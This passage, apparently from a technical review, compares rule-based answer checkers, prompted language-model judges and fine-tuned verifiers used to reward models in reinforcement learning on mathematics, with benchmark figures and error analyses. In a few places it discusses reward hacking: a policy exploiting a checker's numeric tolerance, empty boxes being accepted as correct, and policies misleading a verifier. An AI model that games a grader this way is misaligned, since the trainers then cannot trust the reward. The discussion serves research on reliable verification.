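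The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer, so the fault is in one checker's design, not in rules generally. A programmer can fix most of it by requiring an exact match whenever both answers are whole numbers. A small drawback is that the new rule can reject a correct answer that the tolerance accepts, such as 12,001 newtons in a physics problem whose reference answer was rounded to 12,000.

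A policy would probably struggle to exploit this tolerance during training. Unlike an empty box, which requires no work, an answer within 0.01% of the correct number usually requires solving most of the problem.

### Would better rules be enough?

If most false negatives come from careless string handling and poor settings, developers could fix the rules and would have little need for a model judge. Xin's results give this view a good deal of support. If Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration handled spaces and punctuation perfectly, its acceptance rate in Xin's audit would rise from 79.9 to about 98.6 per cent. Gupta and Joshi also attribute many rule errors to configuration. The false negative that Cai and colleagues print is 0.028672 for 448/15625. The two are equal, so any checker that compares numerical values would accept the answer.

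Tests on model-written answers give similar evidence. In Huang and colleagues' test, parsing LaTeX instead of comparing strings raised average recall from 0.86 to 0.93. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) compared three rule-based checkers on 750 responses to HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues assembled because the answers are hard to grade.

| Checker | Recall | Precision | Wrong answers accepted |
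|---|---|---|---|
| verl's `math_reward` | 10.1% | 97.5% | 0.3% |
| Math-Verify, called directly | 38.6% | 96.1% | 1.6% |
| verl's `math_verify` module | 68.4% | 100% | 0% |

The best of these checkers accepted nearly seven times as many correct answers as the worst and no wrong ones, so better rules can recover many correct answers without losing precision. But even the best checker rejected almost a third of the correct answers. Tao and colleagues note that Math-Verify had trouble with differences in ordering, such as a list compared with a set. All these recall figures are much lower than a developer should expect on ordinary data, because Prime Verifier had already rejected at least one correct answer to every problem in the set.

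Xin's audit is weaker evidence that rules are enough than it first appears. A program generated each rewrite without using the question, and another program can usually undo such a change. The test could never include an answer like "Stopped" in place of a full sentence about a stopped clock, so it leaves out much of the class that Xu and colleagues found most common.

The answers that Math-Verify still rejected in Huang and colleagues' data also suggest that clean-up has limits. The researchers describe these cases as often non-trivial, with transformations and calculations that would take a lot of work to cover with hand-written rules. The obstacle is mainly the amount of work, since a programmer can add a conversion from degrees to radians, then a table of units, and each addition will recover some answers.

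Cases are harder when the same two strings should match for one question but not for another. Sorting both lists before comparing them fixes the pairs in Xu and colleagues' example, where the order of the solutions is irrelevant. But a checker that sorts the coordinates of a point in the same way accepts (2, 5) for (5, 2). Similarly, a checker that ignores symbol names matches $a, b$ with $\alpha, \beta$, so it would accept a wrong answer in a problem that defines all four as different lengths. Adding more rules of this kind raises recall but lowers the near-perfect precision that makes rule-based checkers attractive as rewards.

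A program can use parts of the question too, for instance by searching for "in degrees" or "ordered pair". This works for phrases that its programmer expected, but no fixed list of phrases covers paraphrased answers such as "odd" for "any odd number of participants". A well-configured parser may well be enough for competition problems with numerical answers. It probably isn't enough for Skywork-OR1 or general science, although nobody has measured how much of the gap on those datasets would remain if the rules were thoroughly cleaned up.

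## General-purpose language models prompted to compare answers

Whether "odd" matches "any odd number of participants" depends on the question, which a language model can take into account. The simplest way to turn a general-purpose model into a checker is to describe the task in a prompt, without further training. A model prompted this way recognises many correct answers that rules reject, but it also misjudges some pairs that a rule would match immediately.

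### Choices in the prompt

Huang and colleagues wrote one prompt for GPT-4o, whose verdicts they treated as correct, and a shorter one for the small open models they tested as judges.

| | Prompt for GPT-4o | Prompt for the tested judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question included | Yes | No |
| Policy's text | Extracted answer | Extracted answer |
| Relation to test | Same meaning or information, given the question | Mathematical equivalence |
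| Solving the problem | GPT-4o need not do it | No problem to solve |
| Meaningless answers | No instruction | Reject them |
| Form of the verdict | A labelled score of 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 inside `\boxed{}` |

The prompts for the tested judges omit the question to reduce overthinking, meaning long reasoning that goes beyond what the comparison needs. Without the question, a judge cannot tell whether (2, 5) is a point or an interval, or whether the task was to factor a polynomial. The omission also puts these judges at a disadvantage in the study, because GPT-4o had the question when it produced the labels. If a judge rejects a formula for $C_n^4$ because it cannot tell that the problem is about counting, the study counts this as the judge's error, although a different prompt might have prevented it.

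A developer must also decide how much of the policy's output to give the judge. Huang and colleagues gave it only the extracted answer. In VerifyBench, a test set for judges, Yan and colleagues pair each question and reference answer with a model's whole response. A judge that reads the whole response can find an answer that the policy did not box, and can look up what a symbol stands for. But it also has to work out which of several candidate answers is the final one, and when the answer is wrong, it reads the policy's argument for that answer too.

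All the prompted judges in Huang and colleagues' test wrote out reasoning before the verdict, which lets them convert units or expand a product first. Most of them always chose the most probable next token, but the DeepSeek-R1-Distill judges, which write much longer reasoning, sampled with some randomness to avoid repetitive output. They can therefore give different verdicts on the same pair of answers in different runs.

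Neither prompt has rules for rounding, units, order or simplified form, so how these are graded depends on the model. A developer could add a sentence such as "ignore the order of the solutions unless the question asks for an ordered pair", but the model may not follow it every time.

The instruction not to solve the problem matters because the reference is usually more reliable than the judge's own solution. When Yan and colleagues removed the reference from the prompt, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 95.8 to 78.9 per cent, and that of the smaller Qwen3-8B fell from 94.0 to 75.8 per cent, on a test where guessing scores 50 per cent. A judge that solves the problem anyway and relies on its own result loses part of this advantage. The worst case is a problem on which the judge and the policy make the same mistake.

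Finally, a program has to find the verdict in the judge's output. A boxed verdict is convenient, but `\boxed{1}` is also how a model writes the answer to a problem whose answer is 1. If the judge starts solving such a problem and boxes its result, the program will record an acceptance. The labelled score makes this mix-up less likely.

Sometimes the output contains no verdict. If the program counts this as a rejection, recall falls but precision does not. Missing verdicts may explain why the very small Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored only 44 per cent on VerifyBench, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, though Yan and colleagues don't report how often they occurred.

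### π/4 against 45°

Huang and colleagues print one judgment in full. The question gives acute angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with $\sin\alpha = \frac{\sqrt5}{5}$ and $\sin(\alpha-\beta) = -\frac{\sqrt{10}}{10}$, and asks for $\beta$. The reference answer is $\pi/4$ and the policy's answer is 45°. The judge was a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model, with 7 billion parameters according to the example's caption and 1.5 billion according to its label.

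1. In its private reasoning, the judge notes that one answer is in degrees and the other in radians.
2. It converts the policy's answer: $45 \times \frac{\pi}{180} = \frac{\pi}{4}$.
3. It concludes that the two answers are the same angle and ends the private reasoning.
4. It then writes an explanation, in which it converts in the other direction: $\frac{\pi}{4} \times \frac{180°}{\pi} = 45°$.
5. It closes with `\boxed{1}`, which the program reads as an acceptance.

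Finding $\beta$ takes several steps of trigonometry, but comparing the answers takes a single multiplication. The judge never uses the two sines. Its step 4 only confirms what step 2 had already established. This repetition is harmless here, but in a longer chain each extra step could introduce an error.

### Accuracy on the answers that rules reject

Huang and colleagues tested six prompted judges on the answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B that Math-Verify had not accepted. They also ran each judge on all the model's answers. The table gives averages over the four mathematical datasets.

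| Judge | Precision, unaccepted answers | Recall, unaccepted answers | Precision, all answers | Recall, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
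| Math-Verify | – | – | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The precision figures on unaccepted answers look poor mainly because most of these answers are wrong. The random baseline's precision suggests that about 17 per cent are correct. Out of 1,000 such answers, Qwen2.5-7B would then accept about 87 of the 170 correct ones and 17 of the 830 wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B would accept about 100 correct and 27 wrong ones. Its precision is 0.79 even though it would accept only about 3 per cent of the wrong answers.

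The judges are weaker on recall. Even the best of them misses about two in five of the correct answers that Math-Verify had not accepted. They also help least on Skywork-OR1, where Math-Verify has its lowest recall. Qwen2.5-7B recovers 34 per cent of the missed answers there, compared with 68 per cent on Open-Reasoner-Zero.

Judges with 7 billion parameters were clearly more precise (0.79 to 0.84) than those with 1.5 billion (0.66 to 0.68). Differences between judges of the same size are less certain. Math-Verify misses only about 5 per cent of correct answers on MATH, so each judge's recall there is measured on at most about 50 answers, and a gap of 0.10 is a difference of at most about five answers.

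### Why small reasoning models fail on easy pairs

Qwen2.5-7B and Math-Verify both have a recall of 0.93 on the full set of answers, but Qwen2.5-7B accepts half of the correct answers that Math-Verify misses. It must therefore reject some correct answers that Math-Verify accepts, and the averages imply that this share is about 4 per cent. The same calculation gives about 22 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Most of these rejected answers should be easy to match to the reference answer, since Math-Verify does so with hand-written rules.

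Huang and colleagues attribute such failures to small models overthinking straightforward cases. Reasoning models tend to continue after they have found the answer. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that they used up to 1,953 per cent more tokens than ordinary models on trivial arithmetic. Their first solution was correct in over 92 per cent of cases. A judge that continues after finding a match may wrongly conclude that the answers differ, or may never give a verdict. Huang and colleagues don't report how often each happened.

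Only the model that is both small and trained to reason at length rejects a high share of the correct answers that Math-Verify accepts. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which also reasons at length but is larger, rejects about 5 per cent of them, and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is small but reasons briefly, rejects about 4 per cent. Withholding the question from the judge did not prevent the high rate. A developer who wants a judge that needs little compute may therefore do better with an ordinary small model than with a reasoning model of the same size.

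### VerifyBench and its hard set

Yan and colleagues tested many more judges than Huang and colleagues did, and used labels from humans rather than from a language model. They collected questions with reference answers from 41 sources and sorted them into four types: numbers, expressions, multiple choice and free text. Twenty-two models then answered 8,000 of the questions, which gave 176,000 responses.

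Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, provisionally labelled each response as correct or wrong. For each question, the researchers drew two responses it had marked correct and two it had marked wrong. At least two people labelled every response, and a further annotator settled disagreements. The finished benchmark has 1,000 questions, 250 of each type, and every question has one correct and one wrong response. Just over half of the 2,000 items are mathematical, and the rest test logic or general reasoning.

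For VerifyBench-Hard, the researchers generated about 1.45 million responses and had five strong models judge them. They kept cases where the judges split three to two, sampled 2,000 of these and gave them to human annotators. The final set has 1,000 items, 291 correct and 709 wrong. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Checker | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9 | 87.9 |
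| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 95.2 | 86.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 94.8 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 92.4 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 83.3 | 54.7 |
| Math-Verify | 67.0 | 76.0 |
| Rejecting every answer | 50.0 | 70.9 |

In Yan and colleagues' results, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B score 21 and 24 points lower on the hard set than on the standard set, but gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, scores only 8 points lower. These results contradict their statement that the best accuracy on the hard set is 72.4 per cent, about 20 points below the standard set.

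A checker that rejects every answer would score 70.9 per cent on the hard set, so GPT-4o's 72.6 per cent shows little skill at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Math-Verify's 76.0 per cent is also less impressive than it looks, because most answers in the set are wrong, which favours a strict checker.

The selection also lowers the scores of the five models whose verdicts determined which items were included. If they split three to two on every item, two or three of them are wrong each time, so their average accuracy must be between 40 and 60 per cent. Their reported scores average about 61 per cent, probably because some verdicts changed when the models ran again. Qwen3-32B was one of the five, so part of its drop comes from how the researchers built the set. GPT-4o's drop is better evidence of a real weakness because its verdicts played no part in the selection.

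Many of the errors on the hard set are wrong answers accepted as correct. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct made 453 errors, but only 291 of the answers are correct, so at least 162 of its errors must be false positives.

A similar selection effect may explain why Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct does so badly on the standard set, where it scores lower than the much smaller Qwen3-4B. When most responses to a question are correct, many of the few that Llama marked wrong will in fact be correct. The researchers drew equal numbers of responses that Llama had marked correct and wrong, so they probably included more of these grading errors than a random sample would.

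Larger models score higher within a model family. Qwen3-1.7B scores 81.1 per cent, Qwen3-4B 92.0 and Qwen3-8B 94.0. Size is a poor guide across generations, since Qwen3-4B almost equals the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. In a small training experiment, Yan and colleagues found that judges that scored higher on the benchmark led to larger gains.

Language-model judges share some of the weaknesses of rule-based checkers. GPT-4o was right on 95 per cent of numerical items overall, but on only 87 per cent of those with several values. Yan and colleagues found that models often reject such answers because the values are in a different order. On equations, GPT-4o was right 78 per cent of the time. The researchers attribute errors of this kind to judges rejecting long unsimplified expressions without working out whether they equal the reference. Symbolic software does check whether the two are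 equal, provided it can parse both.

### A judge that was wrong half the time

One comparison in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* seems to show that language models are very bad at this task. Cai and colleagues graded Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 with both their rule and an "LLM verifier". The rule made 52 false negatives and no false positives. The language model made 81 false negatives (16.2 per cent) and 168 false positives (33.6 per cent), so it was wrong on 249 of the 500 answers.

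Like the rule's 10.4 per cent, these percentages are shares of all 500 answers. The verifier rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. At most 419 answers were therefore wrong, so it accepted at least 40 per cent of the wrong answers. At most 332 were correct, so it rejected at least 24 per cent of the correct answers.

However, the result probably concerns a fine-tuned verifier rather than a general-purpose judge. Cai and colleagues don't name the verifier in this comparison, but the only language-model verifier in their experimental setup is TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned to check answers. Some of the training experiments use a language model as the only source of reward, and others use one only to recheck answers that the rule has rejected. In the case study, the language model appears to grade every answer, as in the first kind of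 experiment.

The answers were also unusual because they came from a base model, which has had no training in following instructions. The false positive that the researchers print is an empty box, and if many of the 168 were like this, the comparison mainly measures how the verifier handles malformed output. In Huang and colleagues' test, where a fully trained reasoning model wrote the answers, prompted 7-billion-parameter judges accepted only 2 or 3 per cent of the wrong answers that had reached them. The 33.6 per cent figure therefore applies to one verifier on one kind of output and is a poor estimate of how often prompted judges accept wrong answers.

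### Judges in benchmark grading

Researchers now use prompted judges to grade models much stronger than the judges themselves. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) compare the written solutions of recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 382 competition problems from the benchmarks MathArena and IMO-AnswerBench. An older model, gpt-oss-120b, decides whether each final answer matches the reference. It then checks separately whether the solution is complete, which should remove some answers reached by luck. The researchers use a cheaper judge because the strongest models cost too much to run at this scale, and they chose problems with known answers partly to make grading easier.

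The two steps, comparing answers and judging completeness, were checked together against GPT-5.4's judgments on 200 solutions, and disagreements were settled by hand. The accuracy was 93.5 per cent, with 13 errors. This doesn't show how accurate the answer comparison is on its own, since judging completeness is much harder and may account for most of the errors. Nobody reviewed the cases where both models agreed, so any mistake they shared would go unnoticed. Both models come from OpenAI, which may make shared mistakes more likely.

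VerifyBench gives a rough estimate of the error from comparison alone: gpt-oss-120b was wrong on 2 per cent of numerical items and 5 per cent of expressions. An error rate of 2 per cent would affect about eight of the 382 problems. Such errors would barely change the ranking if they affected all models equally, but a model that writes its answers in a form the judge tends to reject would lose points for its notation. In Petrov and colleagues' benchmark, its rejected solutions would also be missing from the style comparisons, which include only solutions that passed the filter.

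Some uses have no reference answer. Iwase and colleagues test five open models on recent mathematics competitions and on FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of hard science problems. Their method cuts off a solution three quarters of the way through, has the model finish it again, and gives more weight to answers that reappear. This requires a judge to decide whether two answers from the same model match. If the judge matches answer A with B and B with C but not A with C, there is no consistent way to count the votes.

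A model may also judge its own answers, for instance when researchers test their usual judge alongside other models. Petrov and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models came close to human accuracy at judging proofs but may have done worse on their own proofs. They also cite evidence that judges prefer their own writing. Those findings concern proofs and open-ended text, where the judge has to make its own assessment. A reference answer leaves much less room for preference, so the effect on answer matching is probably smaller. The effect could still appear if the judge solves the problem, repeats its earlier mistake and then treats the reference as unreliable. Researchers could measure this with human-labelled answers from many models, by comparing each judge's error rates on its own answers and on other models' answers.

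The newest general-purpose judges in Yan and colleagues' results date from mid-2025, and Huang and colleagues' prompted judges are older. Newer flagship models probably make fewer mistakes, since the strongest reasoning models did much better than GPT-4o on the hard set. But developers rarely want to pay for a flagship model to grade millions of rollouts, so the results for small models still matter for training.

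## Small models trained to verify answers

Developers can fine-tune a small model on many graded answers instead of relying on a prompt. These verifiers learn conventions that a short prompt leaves out, such as treating 4.9 N·m as a match for 4.9 J. Most have between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, and the smaller ones need little enough computation to grade every rollout. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the best of these verifiers recovered far more wrongly rejected answers than prompted models several times its size.

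### From graded answers to a verifier

Most developers follow roughly the same steps:

1. They collect questions with reference answers and have one or more models answer them. Using several models exposes the verifier to more ways of writing the same answer.
2. They label each response as matching the reference or not, with a stronger model, with people or with both.
3. They add harder examples, such as correct answers rewritten in unusual notation.
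4. They fine-tune a small language model to produce the right verdict when it receives the question, the reference and the response.

R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, which Huang and colleagues built for their own experiments, is a small example that skips the third step. They took 1,000 questions from DeepScaleR, sampled eight answers to each from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and had GPT-4o label the answers. The verifier was meant to write out its reasoning, so it also needed examples of reasoning to imitate. The researchers sampled these from the model they were going to train, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, eight judgments at a time. They discarded duplicates and any judgment whose verdict differed from GPT-4o's, then trained the model for three passes on the roughly 20,000 judgments that remained.

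This method, called rejection fine-tuning, gets no training data from pairs of answers that the small model never judges correctly, so it mostly makes the model more consistent at what it can already do. That suited one of the researchers' aims, to stop the model from overthinking easy pairs.

### xVerify

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, put much more work into the data. Nineteen models answered questions from 24 benchmarks under eight prompt styles, producing 191,600 responses. The researchers drew 36,941 of these for training. GPT-4o labelled each one twice, using two different prompts, and people checked the cases where the labels differed and the harder mathematical problems.

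For the hard variants, GPT-4o rewrote reference answers and final answers in three to five equivalent forms. For example, $\frac{\pi}{2} - 2\alpha$ became "0.5 * pi - 2 * alpha", and 2700 became "Two thousand seven hundred". Other rewrites changed the sentence that states the answer. This enlarged the training set to 43,204 examples, 15,838 of them mathematical. The mathematical rewrites keep the value of the answer, so they should teach a model to tolerate unfamiliar notation. The wrong mathematical answers in the data are mistakes that the answering models made, because the rewrites don't turn correct answers into near misses, such as a count that is off by one.

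The researchers fine-tuned 14 models from five families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each model reads the question, the reference answer and the whole response, then outputs "Correct" or "Incorrect" without any reasoning. It therefore has to find the final answer, sometimes among several candidates, and compare it with the reference. Its instructions are to use the last answer if the response corrects an earlier one, and to reject a response whose final answer is unclear.

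The table shows percentage accuracy on mathematical questions. People labelled every item in both sets. The generalisation set uses benchmarks that were not in the training data.

| Checker | Test set | Generalisation set |
|---|---|---|
| xVerify-0.5B-I | 94.6 | 91.9 |
| xVerify-7B-I | 96.4 | 94.9 |
| xVerify-14B-Ia | 96.2 | 95.7 |
| xVerify-32B-I | 96.3 | 95.6 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 95.8 | 94.8 |
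| Math-Verify | 86.7 | 87.7 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that accuracy on the test set stops rising beyond 7 billion parameters because larger models overfit. The evidence for this is weak, since the accuracy of the 7-billion and 32-billion versions differs by about three of the 2,331 mathematical items.

The smallest model generalises less well than its 91.9 per cent accuracy suggests. Judging by the weaker checkers' results, at least 78 per cent of the mathematical answers in the generalisation set are wrong, so a checker that rejected everything would score at least that much. The drop is clearer in the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and gives no credit for correct rejections. It falls from 93.7 to 80.0 for the smallest model and from 95.7 to 90.2 for the 14-billion-parameter one.

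Math-Verify scored lower partly because many prompts did not require a fixed answer format, so a rule-based checker could fail to find the final answer.

### Three other designs

In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) wanted to train policies on mathematics and also on physics, chemistry and finance, where rules reject too many correct answers. They collected questions with human-written answers from educational websites and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write eight solutions to each. They dropped questions that Gemini always or never answered correctly, which left about 230,000. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on Gemini's solutions and its verdicts on them to produce General-Verifier.

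General-Verifier reads the question $q$, the reference answer $g$ and the short answer $s$ extracted from the response. It then samples an output from

$$P(y \mid q, g, s)$$

where $y$ consists of written reasoning followed by "true" or "false". In one example, the question asks for a line in three dimensions. The reference is $x = 4+8t$, $y = 1+2t$, $z = 17-t$, and the answer gives only the three expressions on the right. A rule-based checker rejected this answer, but General-Verifier accepted it.

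Ma and colleagues tested General-Verifier on 50,000 answers that Gemini had judged correct. It accepted 78.7 per cent of them, while a checker built on Math-Verify accepted 22.2 per cent. The test measures only recall relative to Gemini's judgments, so a program that accepted every answer would have scored 100 per cent.

CompassVerifier, which Liu and colleagues presented at the EMNLP conference in 2025, comes in versions with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Besides "correct" and "incorrect", it can return "invalid" for a response that breaks off or repeats itself without reaching an answer. This third verdict isn't necessary for a reward of 0 or 1, but it lets developers count failed outputs separately from mathematical mistakes. Liu and colleagues made the training data harder by rewriting formulas and generating examples from error patterns they had identified by hand.

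Su, Yu and colleagues, in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), collected their training data during reinforcement learning. They used the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, saved the policy's responses along with the verdicts, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 160,000 of these examples. The data therefore includes the kinds of answers a policy writes partway through training, which benchmark responses may lack. It also includes any mistakes the larger judge made.

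The model trained by Su and colleagues can return a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict. If it assigns a probability of 0.7 to a match, the rollout gets a reward of 0.7, so a doubtful match earns less than a clear one. Su and colleagues assessed the model mainly by evaluating the policies they trained with it, so its accuracy is hard to compare with xVerify's.

### Generative and discriminative verifiers

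General-Verifier is a generative verifier because it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Huang and colleagues call xVerify discriminative because it gives its verdict directly, without writing out any reasoning, although it is also a language model and generates the word "Correct" as it would any other text.

Other researchers define "generative" differently. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) describes a model fine-tuned to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct. The model writes no reasoning, and its score is the probability of "Yes". The paper still counts it as generative because its verdict is an ordinary token, unlike the output of reward models that produce only a number. By that definition, xVerify would be generative too. For grading, it is more useful to distinguish models by whether they write anything before the verdict, because that text affects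 what the model can work out, how long it takes and how a policy might mislead it.

Written reasoning should help when a comparison takes several steps. To match $2^{-2/3}$ with $\frac{1}{\sqrt[3]{4}}$, a generative verifier can first write $2^{2/3} = \sqrt[3]{4}$ and then compare, while a discriminative verifier has to do the whole comparison before it outputs anything.

In an early comparison, the Kimi Team trained two reward models for Kimi k1.5, each on about 800,000 examples. One outputs a single number, and the other writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In manual spot checks, the first was right about 84.4 per cent of the time and the second about 98.5 per cent. The team used the second in reinforcement learning. The comparison is fairly direct because the models had similar amounts of training data, but spot checks by a system's own developers are weak evidence for the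 exact figures.

ByteDance built Seed-Verifier, which gives a direct verdict, and Seed-Thinking-Verifier, which learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length. On 456 hand-labelled examples, Seed-Verifier scored 82.7 per cent and Seed-Thinking-Verifier scored 99.3 per cent. But ByteDance had picked these examples from cases that Seed-Verifier handled unreliably, so the gap on ordinary answers must be much smaller. On the training data, the company reports over 98 per cent for Seed-Verifier and over 99 per cent for Seed-Thinking-Verifier.

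Written reasoning does not always improve a verifier's accuracy. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason before its verdict, its accuracy on mathematics barely changed, rising by 0.1 points on the test set and falling by 0.1 on the generalisation set. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that generative verifiers have often scored lower than discriminative reward models on benchmarks, because generating text is harder than classifying it. In *Generative Verifiers*, however, the generative models scored higher on mathematics and string manipulation, and combining reasoning with majority voting improved their results further.

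The last two works mostly concern verifiers that have no reference answer and must judge the solution itself. With a reference, many comparisons are so easy that reasoning adds little. Reasoning probably helps most with the long formulas that rule-based checkers also handle poorly. However, a discriminative verdict takes only a few tokens, and xVerify wrongly accepted empty or superficial outputs much less often than the generative verifiers that Huang and colleagues tested.

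### Accuracy on the answers that rules reject

Huang and colleagues ran four trained verifiers on the same answers that their prompted judges graded. The first two columns of figures cover the answers that Math-Verify had not accepted, and the last column covers all answers. All figures are averages over the four mathematical datasets.

| Model | Precision, unaccepted answers | Recall, unaccepted answers | Recall, all answers |
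|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, prompted | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, prompted | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| General-Verifier (1.5B) | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

Suppose again that 170 of 1,000 unaccepted answers are correct. The prompted Qwen2.5-1.5B would accept about 92 of the correct answers and 47 wrong ones. General-Verifier, which has the same number of parameters, would accept about 146 correct answers and 16 wrong ones. General-Verifier would therefore accept about nine correct answers for each wrong one, compared with about two for the prompted model.

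Training helps most on Skywork-OR1, where rules and prompted judges both do badly. General-Verifier recovered 84 per cent of the correct answers that Math-Verify had missed there, and xVerify-3B recovered 71 per cent, while none of the six prompted judges recovered more than 46 per cent. Trained verifiers also make fewer mistakes on easy pairs. Based on the averages, General-Verifier rejects an estimated 2 per cent of the correct answers that Math-Verify accepts, while the prompted DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B rejects about 22 per cent.

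Some of this gain comes from a difference in prompts rather than from training. Huang and colleagues included the question in the trained verifiers' prompts but not in the prompted judges', so only the verifiers' prompts showed that $C_n^4$ answers a counting problem. Nobody has reported how the prompted judges would do with the question included.

The labels may also favour xVerify and R1-Distill-Verifier, because GPT-4o supplied training labels for both as well as the verdicts that this test treats as correct. The two verifiers may have learned GPT-4o's conventions on rounding or units. General-Verifier learned from Gemini and still came first, which makes its result more convincing.

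The table doesn't show whether reasoning causes General-Verifier's lead over xVerify-3B, because the two also differ in base model and training data. xVerify was also trained on whole responses but tested here on extracted answers. R1-Distill-Verifier writes out its reasoning too, but its recall only matches that of the much smaller xVerify-0.5B. Training data probably matters at least as much as whether the model writes out its reasoning.

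### A second benchmark called VerifyBench

Two unrelated benchmarks share the name VerifyBench. Yan and colleagues' benchmark has 2,000 items, about half of them mathematical, with responses from 22 models. *VerifyBench: A Systematic Benchmark for Evaluating Reasoning Verifiers Across Domains* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,989 expert-level questions, about 1,000 each from mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. A single model, QwQ-32B, generated all the responses. Two people labelled each response and a third reviewed the labels; 45 per cent of the responses were correct.

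Li and colleagues tested verifiers on either the boxed answer or the whole response, with output limits of 8 or about 4,000 tokens. With boxed answers and the 8-token limit, a 9-billion-parameter xVerify model had the highest overall accuracy, 89.1 per cent. It scored 96.5 per cent in chemistry, 91.8 in physics and 89.2 in biology. If the overall figure is an average over four subjects of equal size, its accuracy in mathematics was about 79 per cent.

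That is far below the 95.9 per cent that the same model scored on mathematics in xVerify's own test set. Harder questions may explain part of the drop. The labels may also contribute, because the annotators could use the whole response to interpret an answer, while the verifier received only the boxed answer.

The 8-token limit and the prompt both favour xVerify. A generative verifier can hardly finish its reasoning in 8 tokens, and every model received the prompt xVerify was trained on. The results are therefore weak evidence of how General-Verifier compares with xVerify.

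Across their experiments, Li and colleagues found that specialised verifiers were more accurate than general-purpose models, which accepted more valid variants of an answer but also more wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi repeat this as a finding about trained verifiers in general, but in Huang and colleagues' test the trained verifiers had higher recall than the prompted judges.

The two results are compatible because the comparisons differ. Huang and colleagues compared trained verifiers with prompted models of at most 7 billion parameters, on mathematics alone. Li and colleagues included prompted models of up to 32 billion parameters and subjects where the same answer may be written as "NaCl" or "sodium chloride". A large general-purpose model was probably trained on more of these alternative names than a small verifier was.

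### Newer verifiers and newer general-purpose models

In 2026, Zhao and colleagues compiled reported accuracies for several trained verifiers. They also ran GPT-5.4-Mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, with each benchmark's official prompt. In the table, VerifyBench is Yan and colleagues' version, and VerifierBench is a separate benchmark from CompassVerifier's developers. Figures are percentages.

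| Checker | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | VerifierBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B | 92.0 | 83.1 | 80.8 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.6 | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | – | 90.3 | 93.0 |
| CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B | 96.6 | 91.9 | – |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, prompted | 96.3 | 90.3 | 90.8 |

CompassVerifier beats xVerify by 10 points on its own developers' benchmark but by less than 1 point on VerifyBench. The smaller gap is better evidence of how the two compare on ordinary answers, because a verifier trained by a benchmark's designers has probably learned that benchmark's conventions. On the hard set, where the models disagree most, CompassVerifier leads by about 5 points, but it is four times as large as xVerify.

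CoSineVerifier can use external tools to run calculations and convert units instead of doing the arithmetic in text. It has only 4 billion parameters but scores highest on both versions of VerifyBench. This suggests that access to exact computation can largely make up for a model's small size, at least when grading scientific and mathematical answers.

GPT-5.4-Mini equals or beats CompassVerifier-32B on all three benchmarks without any training as a verifier. Fine-tuning gave small models a large advantage over the prompted judges of 2024 and early 2025, but newer general-purpose models have closed much of that gap. A developer may still prefer a trained verifier with open weights, which can run on the same machines as the policy and won't change when a provider updates its service.

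## What wrongly rejected answers cost in training, and what a judge recovers

Suppose GRPO samples eight rollouts for a problem and three of them are correct. The table shows what happens if the checker accepts all three, two, one or none. The last column gives the total advantage of the three correct rollouts.

| Correct rollouts accepted | Advantage of each accepted rollout | Advantage of each wrongly rejected rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout | Total for the three correct rollouts |
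|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1.29 | none | −0.77 | +3.87 |
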